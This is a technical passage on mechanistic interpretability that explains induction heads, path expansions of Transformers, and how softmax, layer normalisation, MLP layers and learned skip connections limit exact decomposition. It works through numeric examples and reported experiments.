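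In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the "previous" part of the next position. The models of Elhage and colleagues begin each text with a special start token, which is convenient here because it gives the first A something to attend to. (The start token itself can attend only to itself.) After the first layer, the stream contains:

| Position | Present part | Previous part |
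|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start |
| 1 | A | start |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its queries from the present part and its keys from the previous part. At position 4 the query is A, and only the key at position 2 matches. Suppose a match scores 5 and every other pair scores 0. Since e^5 is about 148, position 2 gets 148/152, or 97%, of the attention. The head's OV matrix then copies the present part of position 2, which is B, into the part that the unembedding reads.

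The match depends on the A at position 1, although the induction head barely attends to that position. That A reaches the key at position 2 through the previous-token head, while the A at position 4 enters the query directly. These two paths give the key-side term, in which A_q is the identity and A_k is the previous-token pattern.

Two tables must have the right contents for this to work:

- The *matching* table, W_E^T W_QK^k W_OV^h W_E, needs large entries where the row and the column are the same token. For this, the virtual weight W_K^k W_O^h must turn the previous-token head's output into keys that line up with the queries for the same token.
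- The *copying* table, W_U W_OV^k W_E, must make each token raise its own logit. This is the same requirement as for a copying head in a one-layer model.

An induction head, unlike a one-layer copying head, uses what followed earlier occurrences of the current token in the same text, so it can continue sequences that never occurred in training.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* builds the attention pattern by hand, using an identity matrix for the matching and a pattern that always attends one position back. On six random vectors repeated three times, this produces the diagonal stripes of a real induction head. The construction contains only one term, whereas the weights of a trained model must also keep the other terms from overwhelming it.

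Real induction heads can also match longer phrases. Elhage and colleagues saw two-layer models with an extra head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They presume this head supplies a both-sides term, in which the query side uses information from one token back and the key side from two. In the text C A B … D A E … C A, the key-side term scores B and E equally because both followed A. The both-sides term compares the C before the final A with the tokens two places before B and E, which are C and D, and so gives B the higher score.

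### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism by tracing K-composition between the previous-token head and several second-layer heads in their two-layer model. The previous-token head also attends, less strongly, to the current token and the token two positions back. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token, for instance among the tokens that make up "Dursley" and "Potters".

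The heads' behavior on a familiar paragraph is weak evidence for a general rule, so they were also tested on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Statistics about which tokens go together are useless on such text, yet the heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy. This confirms what the heads do, but another mechanism could produce the same attention pattern.

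To check the mechanism, the researchers looked at the eigenvalues of both tables. In the copying table, positive eigenvalues are evidence of copying, as in the one-layer models, and in the matching table they mean that tokens tend to match themselves. They plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were in each table, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both were positive.

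The paper itself raises the objection that this test is circular, since the heads were chosen for their large K-composition and then tested partly on the K-composition term. It replies that a large term need not be positive. The matrices M and −M have the same norm, so they give the same composition score, but their eigenvalues have opposite signs. A head with −M would avoid the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The selection also did not favour positive eigenvalues in the copying table.

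The reply is still valid, although the selection was more closely related to the test than they knew at the time. Their faulty composition score measured the norm of a matrix that, apart from the embeddings, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matching table. But the norm doesn't show whether those eigenvalues are positive. Positive eigenvalues show matching only on average, as in the test for copying.

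Training results support the claim that induction heads depend on two layers. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains small Transformers on an artificial copying task. At step 120, no head showed the previous-token or induction pattern. By step 200, as the loss dropped, first-layer heads had become previous-token heads and second-layer heads had become induction heads. Single-layer models failed the task.

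### Why the terms do not add up in the attention pattern

The attention score is exactly the sum of the four terms, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row. A term therefore favours a position only to the extent that it adds more to that position's score than to the scores of competing positions.

In the A B C A example, the key-side term adds 5 to the score of B. Its effect depends on the other scores in the row:

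| Scores of the other four positions | Attention to B |
|---|---|
| all 0 | 97% |
| one at 5, three at 0 | 50% |
| one at 8, three at 0 | 5% |

The key-side term is identical in all three rows. An analyst who looked only at the score between the final A and B would see no difference between the rows.

For the same reason, one can't divide an attention weight into shares for each term. Suppose two terms each add 3 to the score of B, and the scores of the other four positions stay at 0. With neither term, B gets 20% of the attention. Either term alone raises this to 83%, and both together raise it to 99%. Whichever term the analyst adds first raises the weight by 63 percentage points, and the other raises it by 16.

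This also limits attempts to expand the whole model in one step. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* lists ten terms for two layers of one head each. Two skip the second head, and the other eight come from choosing, separately for its queries, keys and values, whether the input has passed through the first head. The paper acknowledges that the expansion is not strictly valid, because the softmax acts on the sum of the score terms rather than on each one. In the table above, the same term produces anything from 5% to 97%, so the paper's phrase "pretty linear" describes the softmax poorly. The expansion is exact for the scores, and for the logits once the attention patterns are frozen, but not across the softmax between them.

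Gradient-based methods, which estimate importance from the effect of a very small change, can also mislead when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. An attention weight p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its score changes. If the match in the example scored 10 instead of 5, the weight on B would be 0.9998 and the rate only about 0.0002, so the key would seem hardly to matter. Yet removing the key-side term would cut the weight to 0.2. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient methods could therefore miss the token before the one an induction head attends to, even though the head depends on it completely.

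### Tracing the circuit edge by edge

Gibson and colleagues applied this kind of expansion to models that also have MLP layers. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences that each came from one of K ten-state Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. When K was small, the models memorised the chains and inferred which one had produced the sequence. When K was above about 94, the models learned to estimate the transition frequencies from the sequence itself, which also works for chains they have never seen.

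The second strategy uses a *statistical induction head*, which attends to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current state and averages the information at those positions. If A has been followed twice by B and once by C, the head's output represents B and C in a two-to-one ratio.

To find the circuits, the researchers first listed the edges of the component graph. Treating each attention layer as a single node gives 15 edges. They then separated the queries and keys, and split the output of the second attention layer according to what it had moved. This split is exact once the attention weights are fixed. The finer graph has 23 edges:

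| Reader | What it can read | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, layer 1 | present state | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| MLP 1 | present state, attention 1 | 2 |
| Queries and keys, layer 2 | present state, attention 1, MLP 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| MLP 2 | the same three, and attention 2's copies of each | 6 |
| Final readout | the same six, and MLP 2 | 7 |

An edge into the keys covers all pairs of paths with the same key-side source, so this graph has fewer items than the full expansion of the scores.

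They ran each model on 512 sequences and saved the vector carried by every edge. Then they replaced one edge's vector at a time with its average over the batch and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the first draft of each circuit, they kept the edges whose normalised effect was above 0.25.

Cutting edges one at a time can identify the wrong set of edges, because one edge may compensate for the loss of another. The researchers therefore cut all the omitted edges together, then tried adding or removing others. For the induction circuit, they then dropped the edge from MLP 1 to MLP 2 and added one from the second attention layer to the readout. In the final circuits, removing any edge made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little. The method worked less well for memorising models trained on 64 or 128 chains, which needed many more edges to recover their performance.

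The induction circuit that Gibson and colleagues found differed slightly from the standard one. In the standard version, the second layer's queries come from the present state and its keys come directly from the first attention layer. In the traced circuit, both came mainly from MLP 1, whose inputs were the present state and the first attention layer's output. The second attention layer also moved MLP 1's output instead of the original states. Gibson and colleagues consider the two versions functionally equivalent and suggest that MLP 1 may clean up or re-encode the pair of states. But the difference matters for virtual weights, because the product of the two attention layers' matrices describes only the direct connection, which fell below the threshold in this model.

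### Which of the four terms does training use?

To study how the circuit forms, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model without MLP layers, in which the states are equivalent by symmetry. The content part of the second layer's score then reduces to four coefficients, one for each row of the table of terms at the start of this section. All four started at zero, and only the key-side coefficient grew. The first layer's preference for the previous position grew alongside it.

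The second layer has no previous state to match until the first layer moves it, and moving it helps little until the second layer can match it. A simple calculation therefore suggests that the model should get stuck at the starting point, where small changes to either step make no difference. But the researchers found two weak statistical biases that push both steps in the right direction.

One bias comes from the path that passes through the first-layer head alone. In these sequences, the next state is slightly more likely than average to repeat the state before the current one, so this path predicts better if the head attends one position back. The path therefore starts the head attending to the previous position, although the finished circuit does not use the path for its predictions. When the researchers removed the bias by replacing the second-to-last state with a random draw, the preference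 for the previous position grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly.

These data favour the key-side term because the next state depends only on the present one, so matching longer phrases brings no benefit. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can read the text on both sides of them, use a different term. Every hidden position contains the same mask token, so the embedding there gives the query no information about what to match.

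Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models of this type and split the scores of their induction heads by component. In the largest term, the same kind of first-layer head supplies both the query and the key. For example, a previous-token head writes the left neighbour of each position, including the gap, at that position. The induction head then attends to a position whose left neighbour matches the gap's. Other induction heads match right neighbours instead. Across six models, the largest term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score of the correct source, and no other term reached 2.4.

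Those numbers exclude competition from positions other than the correct one, but interventions support the same account. The models' induction score, which is the gain in log probability from having the answer elsewhere in the text, was between 3.5 and 4.9. Disabling either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head reduced it by 1.6 to 3.3. Catruna and Radoi also wrote prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and disabling either head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

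Copying was less consistent than matching. One induction head's copying table had a clear diagonal on a sample of 26 tokens, but over the full vocabulary, the head gave the copied token the highest logit for only about one source token in five.

### Induction circuits in larger models

Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that large models form many induction heads, and that K-composition with a previous-token head is again their basic building block. Later studies mostly identify induction heads by where the heads attend, which does not show how they find the right position. Barez and colleagues write in their review that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

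Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested the dependence on previous-token heads in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. The input was 256 random tokens in which only one pair, A B, began to repeat. Setting the output of a few induction heads to zero had these effects on how often the model's top prediction was correct:

| Model | Induction heads removed | Normal accuracy | After removal | After removing random heads in the same layers |
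|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, or nine from OLMo 1B, also reduced accuracy to zero, as the theory predicts. This is only moderate evidence for K-composition, because the models rarely solved the task even with all their heads, and a previous-token head may feed many components besides the induction heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

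The number of heads involved also varies. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads had the full effect, while Pythia 1B kept a trace of the ability until Xu had removed eleven. Some of Pythia's heads also attend strongly to the first token, so they fit more than one category.

MLP layers contribute too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared removing the strongest induction head with removing the MLP layer at the same depth in small open models. Removing the MLP layer had about as large an effect, or a larger one. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16. An MLP layer does far more than support one head, so the comparison does not show that the layer is part of the induction circuit. But together with the route that Gibson and colleagues traced through MLP 1, it is a reason not to assume that attention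 heads alone account for induction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed more broadly that induction heads implement *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. It found that this ability improves abruptly during training, just when induction heads form. The improvement did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared with a different dataset. Afterward, the models became worse at predicting a token when the text departed from its earlier pattern, which is also consistent with the proposal.

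Experiments on larger models support the claim for artificial sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

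How much induction heads matter for in-context learning on ordinary-language tasks depends on the measure used. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups of heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high as one type tended to score fairly high as the other. The researchers therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa.

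With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably. The 2022 study had used a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn.

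*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division between the two measures. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early part of a text, while that from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Models that gained layers during training, or that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

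## Layer normalisation and MLP layers: where exact expansion stops

The path sums so far are exact only for attention-only models without normalisation, whereas nearly all large language models have layer normalisation and MLP layers. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Most of this operation is linear, and for a given text an analyst can record the nonlinear part as one number per read. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to a sum of signals from many paths, and the result generally differs from the sum of what each signal would produce alone. Splitting an MLP layer's output by path therefore requires an approximation or an arbitrary choice.

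### Folding the linear parts of layer normalisation

For a stream vector x, layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns the vectors γ and β, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Many recent models use RMSNorm instead, which omits μ and β and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

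In an appendix to their framework, Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed linear map or a constant. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying x by a fixed matrix C, which removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Multiplying by γ amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix. A component with reading matrix W_I therefore receives

W_I LN(x) = (1/σ) · W_I diag(γ) C x + W_I β.

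An analyst can compute W_I diag(γ) C once and use it instead of W_I in every virtual weight. Skipping this step, called folding, can give wrong answers. Suppose γ = (2, 1) and a component has W_I = [1 0], so it appears to read only the first of two coordinates. The folded matrix is [1 −1], which means the component reads the difference between the coordinates. If an earlier component writes along (1, 1), the raw matrix gives a virtual weight of 1, but the folded matrix gives 0.

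Folding also matters for the claim that rotating the residual stream leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Before folding, the claim fails because γ scales each coordinate differently. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) shows that the claim holds for RMSNorm once the matrices that read from the stream have absorbed γ. RMSNorm then only divides the vector by a quantity proportional to its length, which a rotation does not change.

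### Freezing the scale

The scale σ is a single positive number for each position and each read, so it commutes with every matrix on a path. When a head reads position j, we can fold σ_j into the attention weight, which becomes A_ij/σ_j. If we fix the scales and attention patterns at their values from one run, an attention-only model is again a sum over paths.

Take the earlier example in which head 1 copies the first coordinate into the second and head 2 writes twice the second into the first, and suppose RMSNorm now acts before each head reads. For the token (1, 0), the scale is 0.71 before head 1 and 1.22 before head 2:

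| Path | Divided by | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head 1 only | 0.71 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Head 2 only | 1.22 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Head 1, then head 2 | 0.71 × 1.22 | (2, 0) | (2.31, 0) |
| Sum | | (3, 1) | (3.31, 1.41) |

The sum is exact, but each path has its own divisor. Going by the matrices alone, the two-head path contributes twice as much as the path through head 1. With the divisors included, it contributes 1.63 times as much on this text, and the ratio would be different on another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this as the main drawback of their approach. For example, it prevents a simple comparison between virtual attention heads whose component heads are in different layers.

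The normalisation in the first layer is easier to handle because it acts on the token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues applied it to every column of the embedding matrix in advance, so they could ignore it when computing the skip-trigram tables of their one-layer models.

Freezing the scales also hides the effect that nearly every component has on nearly every later one through the scale. Suppose a third component writes (2, 0) to the stream just before head 2 reads it. Head 2 does not read the first coordinate, so the virtual weight between the two is zero. But the write lengthens the stream vector, which raises the scale from 1.22 to 2.35, and head 2 now writes (1.21, 0) instead of (2.31, 0).

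Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error introduced by freezing the final normalisation scale in GPT-2 small. They calculated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the scale frozen, then removed the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale, and measured the change in the same logit. On average, the two numbers differed by 49% of the size of the measured change (95% interval 30% to 66%).

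The frozen contributions still add up to the exact logits, so this discrepancy is not an error in the path sum. It arises because removing a head also changes the scale applied to everything else. An analyst therefore cannot rely on the frozen contribution to predict the effect of a deletion.

Some neurons seem to work mainly through the layer normalisation scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but change all logits by nearly the same amount. The softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the direct paths from these neurons hardly affect the prediction. But their output also changes the final layer normalisation scale, which makes all the logits larger or smaller and the model more or less confident. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average increased the model's loss.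 An expansion with frozen scales would miss this effect almost completely.

### Models without layer normalisation

Freezing each scale at its value on a particular text reproduces the model exactly on that text. Replacing each scale with one constant for all texts would be more useful, because normalisation could then be folded completely into the weights. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this with GPT-2 small. The scale varies little from text to text, except at the first position and at tokens that mark the end of a text, where it is much larger. Even so, making all the scales constant at once broke the model, and further training could not repair it.

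Heimersheim succeeded by replacing the scales one layer at a time, training the model briefly after each change, and removing the separate constants for the first position and the end-of-text tokens last. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on a single GPU. On web text, the final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the loss was 2.900 without normalisation and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about 0.05.

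Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that kept the scale similar across positions. These are their losses on web text, with the same amount of extra training for both versions of each model:

| Model | With normalisation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
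| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so the difference in averages comes from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. The other sizes were also overconfident, but less so, as one would expect if normalisation helps to regulate confidence. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect.

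In these models, a component's frozen contribution to a logit equals the change from deleting its output from the final stream, so the 49% discrepancy falls to zero. Each direct connection, as described by virtual weights, also has the same strength on every text, and paths through different layers can be compared. But the models still have softmax and MLP layers. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and found that removing normalisation did not make it more accurate. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause the method's errors.

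It is uncertain whether findings about these models apply to the originals. Heimersheim suggests that they might, and takes the models' good performance as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The confidence neurons are an exception. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's stream vector is nearly ten times as long as the others. Baroni and colleagues also found that this vector had an ordinary length in the model without normalisation, and that the share of heads putting at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%.

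### Why an MLP layer does not split

Without normalisation, the paths into an MLP neuron and from the last MLP layer to the logits are linear. In a one-layer Transformer, a neuron's input expands in the same way as the logits, with W_in in place of W_U, so with 12 heads it has 13 paths.

The activation function between these two linear maps does not distribute over a sum. Take the simplest common choice, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If one path contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, then

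ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

The output of 1 cannot be divided uniquely between the two paths. The path that contributes −2 would produce 0 on its own, yet it lowers the output from 3 to 1.

An analyst could record that the neuron was active and treat it as a multiplication by 1, just as attention patterns are treated as constants when attention is frozen. The output then splits exactly into 3 and −2. However, if the analyst removed the path that contributes 3, the frozen neuron would output −2, while the real neuron would output 0 because ReLU never gives a negative output. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which has the same problem.

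Without such freezing, all that remains is the earlier sum of component outputs, written here by block:

x_final = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + … + F_L(x_(L−1)),

where F_l is everything that block l does, including normalisation, and x_l is the stream after block l. There is one term for each block, plus the embedding. If every block were linear, each F_l could be expanded further, and the sum would have 2^L terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, contrast these two cases. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if we count attention and MLP layers separately, which gives 25 terms instead of about 16.8 million.

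A partial expansion is still exact. With attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, each MLP layer's output can serve as a new starting point for linear paths through later heads to the logits or to later neurons. In a one-layer model with 12 heads followed by an MLP layer, the logits have 14 terms: the direct path, one path through each head, and one contribution from the MLP layer. Researchers can also split the MLP layer's contribution by neuron. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons, which is one reason later work replaces MLP layers with transcoders.

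### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues tried to recover a term for each path without making the network linear. They started with the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point, the *centre*, from the function's value and derivatives there. A *jet* of order k is a Taylor series cut off after the kth derivative. An order 0 jet is the value at the centre, and an order 1 jet is a straight-line approximation.

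When the input to a block is a sum x_1 + x_2, they expand the block around each part separately and take a weighted average:

F(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 · (jet of F around x_1) + w_2 · (jet of F around x_2) + remainder.

The weights are not negative and add up to one, and each jet is evaluated at the full input x_1 + x_2.

For a network with two blocks, the final stream is x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_0 + F_1(x_0)). The last term mixes two paths into block 2, one straight from the embedding and one through block 1. Chen and colleagues therefore choose x_0 and F_1(x_0) as centres. At order 0, the last term becomes

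w_1 F_2(x_0) + w_2 F_2(F_1(x_0)) + remainder.

The stream now has four parts, one each for the direct path, block 1 only, block 2 only, and block 1 followed by block 2. The final normalisation is also nonlinear. Expanding it in the same way, with the four parts as centres, gives four terms in the logits and a remainder. Repeating the procedure for L blocks gives 2^L paths.

The ReLU neuron shows how much depends on the choices. Suppose it receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from a head, so its true output is 1. (The theory assumes smooth functions, but ReLU is smooth everywhere except at zero.)

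| Order | Weight on the embedding | Embedding's term | Head's term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, going beyond order 1 does not reduce the remainder, because ReLU is straight on either side of zero and its higher derivatives there are zero. Chen and colleagues state that, in general, remainders need not vanish as the order increases. The head's term is zero in every row, although the head lowers the neuron's output by 2. At order 1, the term labelled with the embedding includes the head's influence, because that jet is evaluated at the full input. Separating the degrees within each jet makes such interactions visible but produces still more terms.

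The analyst chooses the order, the centres and the weights. Chen and colleagues either set the weights equal or adjust them for each input to minimise the remainder. They acknowledge that the expansions are not unique and describe them as ways of rewriting the network, not as strict approximations of it. For a linear network, including the first-order terms reduces the remainder to zero and gives the ordinary path expansion.

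The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. It is a jet expansion of order 0 with a single centre, the intermediate stream vector. Increasing the order gives an "iterative" jet lens. A "joint" jet lens instead uses each block's output as a centre.

Chen and colleagues compared the logits from both lenses with the models' actual logits for several GPT models, using 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity was high and often close to 1, but it varied between model families and sizes. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B with optimised weights, the expansion and the model had the same top token at every position.

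Cosine similarity is a lenient test because it ignores length. The logits (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, but after the softmax the second token has a probability of 73% in the first case and more than 99.99% in the second. A good overall match also doesn't show that the individual terms are meaningful. In the table above, the two rows without a remainder fit the neuron perfectly, but the head's contribution is zero in both.

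If a path avoids attention, its output depends only on the current token, so Chen and colleagues could evaluate it for the whole vocabulary without any text. In OLMo-7B, they found that a path through one of the early MLP layers promotes the ending "-ing". They also used paths through a single head to assign roles to first-layer attention heads. Deleting a head tests its role more directly. Deleting one associated with mathematical text lowered the relevant logit by 0.157, but deleting one associated with phrases such as "into account" lowered the relevant logit by only 0.0001. The second change is too small to support the assigned role, though Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may perform the same function and note that they examined only some of the paths.

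They also compared Llama-2-7B, which scored 21.25 on a benchmark of toxic output, with its chat version, which scored 0. The total probability that the expansion assigned to toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, which they interpret as a sign that the chat model retains toxic knowledge. Results with the most provocative prompts support this interpretation, since the chat model produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. The word pairs alone are weaker evidence because their paths exclude attention, which a chat model needs to respond to the wording of a request.

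### The residual expansion theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, also use Taylor series, but expand every block around the same point. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so that block i changes a vector z into z + λF_i(z). For n blocks, they prove that the final stream is

z + λ Σ_i F_i(z) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F'_j(z) F_i(z) + terms in λ³ and higher,

where z is the embedding and F'_j(z) is the matrix of first derivatives of block j at z.

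The second-order term already appears with two blocks. After block 1, the stream is z + λF_1(z). Block 2 adds λF_2(z + λF_1(z)), whose Taylor expansion is λF_2(z) + λ²F'_2(z)F_1(z) plus smaller terms. Adding one block at a time gives the general result.

The term F'_j(z)F_i(z) estimates the change in block j's output caused by what block i writes. If the blocks are linear, it is exactly the path through blocks i and j. For nonlinear blocks, it differs from F_j(F_i(z)), which a jet expansion of order 0 uses for the same path.

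With a single coordinate, let z = 3, let block 1 write −2, let block 2 be a ReLU, and let λ = 1. The true final stream is 3 − 2 + ReLU(1) = 2. The expansion has a zeroth-order term of 3, first-order terms of −2 and 3, and a second-order term of −2, which also sum to 2. But if block 1 writes −5, the true result is 3 − 5 + ReLU(−2) = −2, whereas the expansion gives 3 − 5 + 3 − 5 = −4. The expansion is wrong here because it uses the ReLU's derivative at z = 3, which doesn't reflect that the neuron switches off below zero.

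Dherin and Munn present the theorem as a precise version of the view that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones. They also use it to explain why very deep networks become unstable without normalisation. Order k has at least C(n, k) terms, so the total number of terms grows at least as fast as 2^n. With λ = 1, the output can become enormous if many terms are of similar size. Setting λ = 1/n turns these growing sums into something close to averages. As an extreme example, suppose a network has 100 blocks and every term has length one before scaling and points in the same direction. The sum would have length 2^100, or about 10^30, with λ = 1, and length 1.01^100, or about 2.7, with λ = 0.01.

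In their experiments, networks without normalisation became hard to train as depth grew, but with scaling by 1/n they could train networks with thousands of layers. Test accuracy was lower than with normalisation, and scaling by 1/√n instead recovered much or all of the difference. One plausible reason is that the terms do not all point the same way. If 100 blocks produced terms at right angles to one another, their squared lengths would add, and λ = 1/√100 = 0.1 would keep the squared length of the sum at about 2.7. Counting terms shows how large the output could become, but its actual size also depends on how far the terms cancel.

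As a way to interpret a trained Transformer, the expansion depends on two choices. The first is to expand around the embedding, although late blocks read a stream that may be very different from it. The second is to order the terms by powers of λ, which is 1 in an ordinary Transformer, so the higher-order terms are not guaranteed to be small. From the third order onward, the terms include second and higher derivatives. A second derivative of block 3 can combine the outputs of blocks 1 and 2, so its diagram is a tree with two branches that meet rather than a single path.

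### When the skip connection is learned

In all these expansions, a block's output passes later blocks with a weight of one, because the residual stream is a plain sum. Some recent models learn these weights. *Attention Residuals* by the Kimi Team (2026), who work at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, starts from the problem that the stream of an ordinary Transformer grows roughly in proportion to its depth, which dilutes each layer's contribution. In the proposed design, the input to layer l is

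Σ_i α_(i→l) v_i,

where v_0 is the embedding and v_i is the output of layer i. The weights α are positive and sum to one. They come from a softmax over scores, and each score is the dot product of a vector that layer l has learned with the normalised output v_i. The weights therefore depend on the text and differ between positions.

The virtual weight between layers i and l has to include this factor:

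α_(i→l) W_I^(l) W_O^(i).

Suppose an ordinary virtual weight is 2, and a later layer reads a weighted sum of the embedding and one earlier layer's output. If their scores are 0 and 1.1, the earlier layer's weight is 0.75 and the connection's strength is 1.5. If the scores swap on another token, the strength falls to 0.5. Equal weights would reproduce the ordinary model, because the normalisation before each read removes any factor common to all sources.

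Freezing the α values at their recorded values makes the input to each layer a sum of earlier outputs with known coefficients again. As with frozen attention, this leaves out how the model computed the coefficients. A component can increase its own weight, which reduces the weight of every other source, so it can affect a later layer that does not read its output directly.

Large models already use a version of this design that groups layers into blocks and uses fewer resources. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and later layers assign one weight to the whole block. The Kimi Team reports that this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Su reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into 8 such blocks, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model with block-level weights. The weights can be concentrated on a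 few sources. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model that weights every layer separately, Su found that the final read used the equivalent of about 19 equally weighted sources out of 49. With 8 blocks, it used the equivalent of 3.6 out of 9.

*Hyper-connections* are the basis of the parallel streams in *DeepSeek-V4*. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, give each layer a vector a for combining the streams into its input, a vector b for distributing its output among them, and a matrix R for mixing the streams as they pass. The virtual weight between layers i and l is then

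(a_l^T R_(l−1) ⋯ R_(i+1) b_i) · W_I^(l) W_O^(i).

The expression in brackets is a single number that replaces the factor of one supplied by the skip connection in an ordinary Transformer. Suppose there are two streams, layer i writes only to the first, layer l reads only from the second, and each layer between them keeps 80% of each stream in place and moves 20% to the other. The number is then 0.2 with one layer in between, 0.32 with two, and nearly 0.5 with ten. If the layers in between did not mix the streams, it would be zero, however large the product of W_I and W_O.

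With unrestricted mixing matrices, this number can also become very large or very small in a deep model. If each layer multiplied a stream by 1.1, the factor after 60 layers would be about 300, and multiplying by 0.9 would reduce it to 0.002. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) identifies this risk in the product of the mixing matrices. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prevents it by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so mixing can spread a signal among the streams but cannot amplify it. *DeepSeek-V4* uses this version.

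The original Transformer also lacked a plain skip connection, because it normalised the stream after each addition instead of before each read. Zhu and colleagues show that this arrangement is equivalent to a single-stream hyper-connection whose weights depend on the variation in the layer's input and output.

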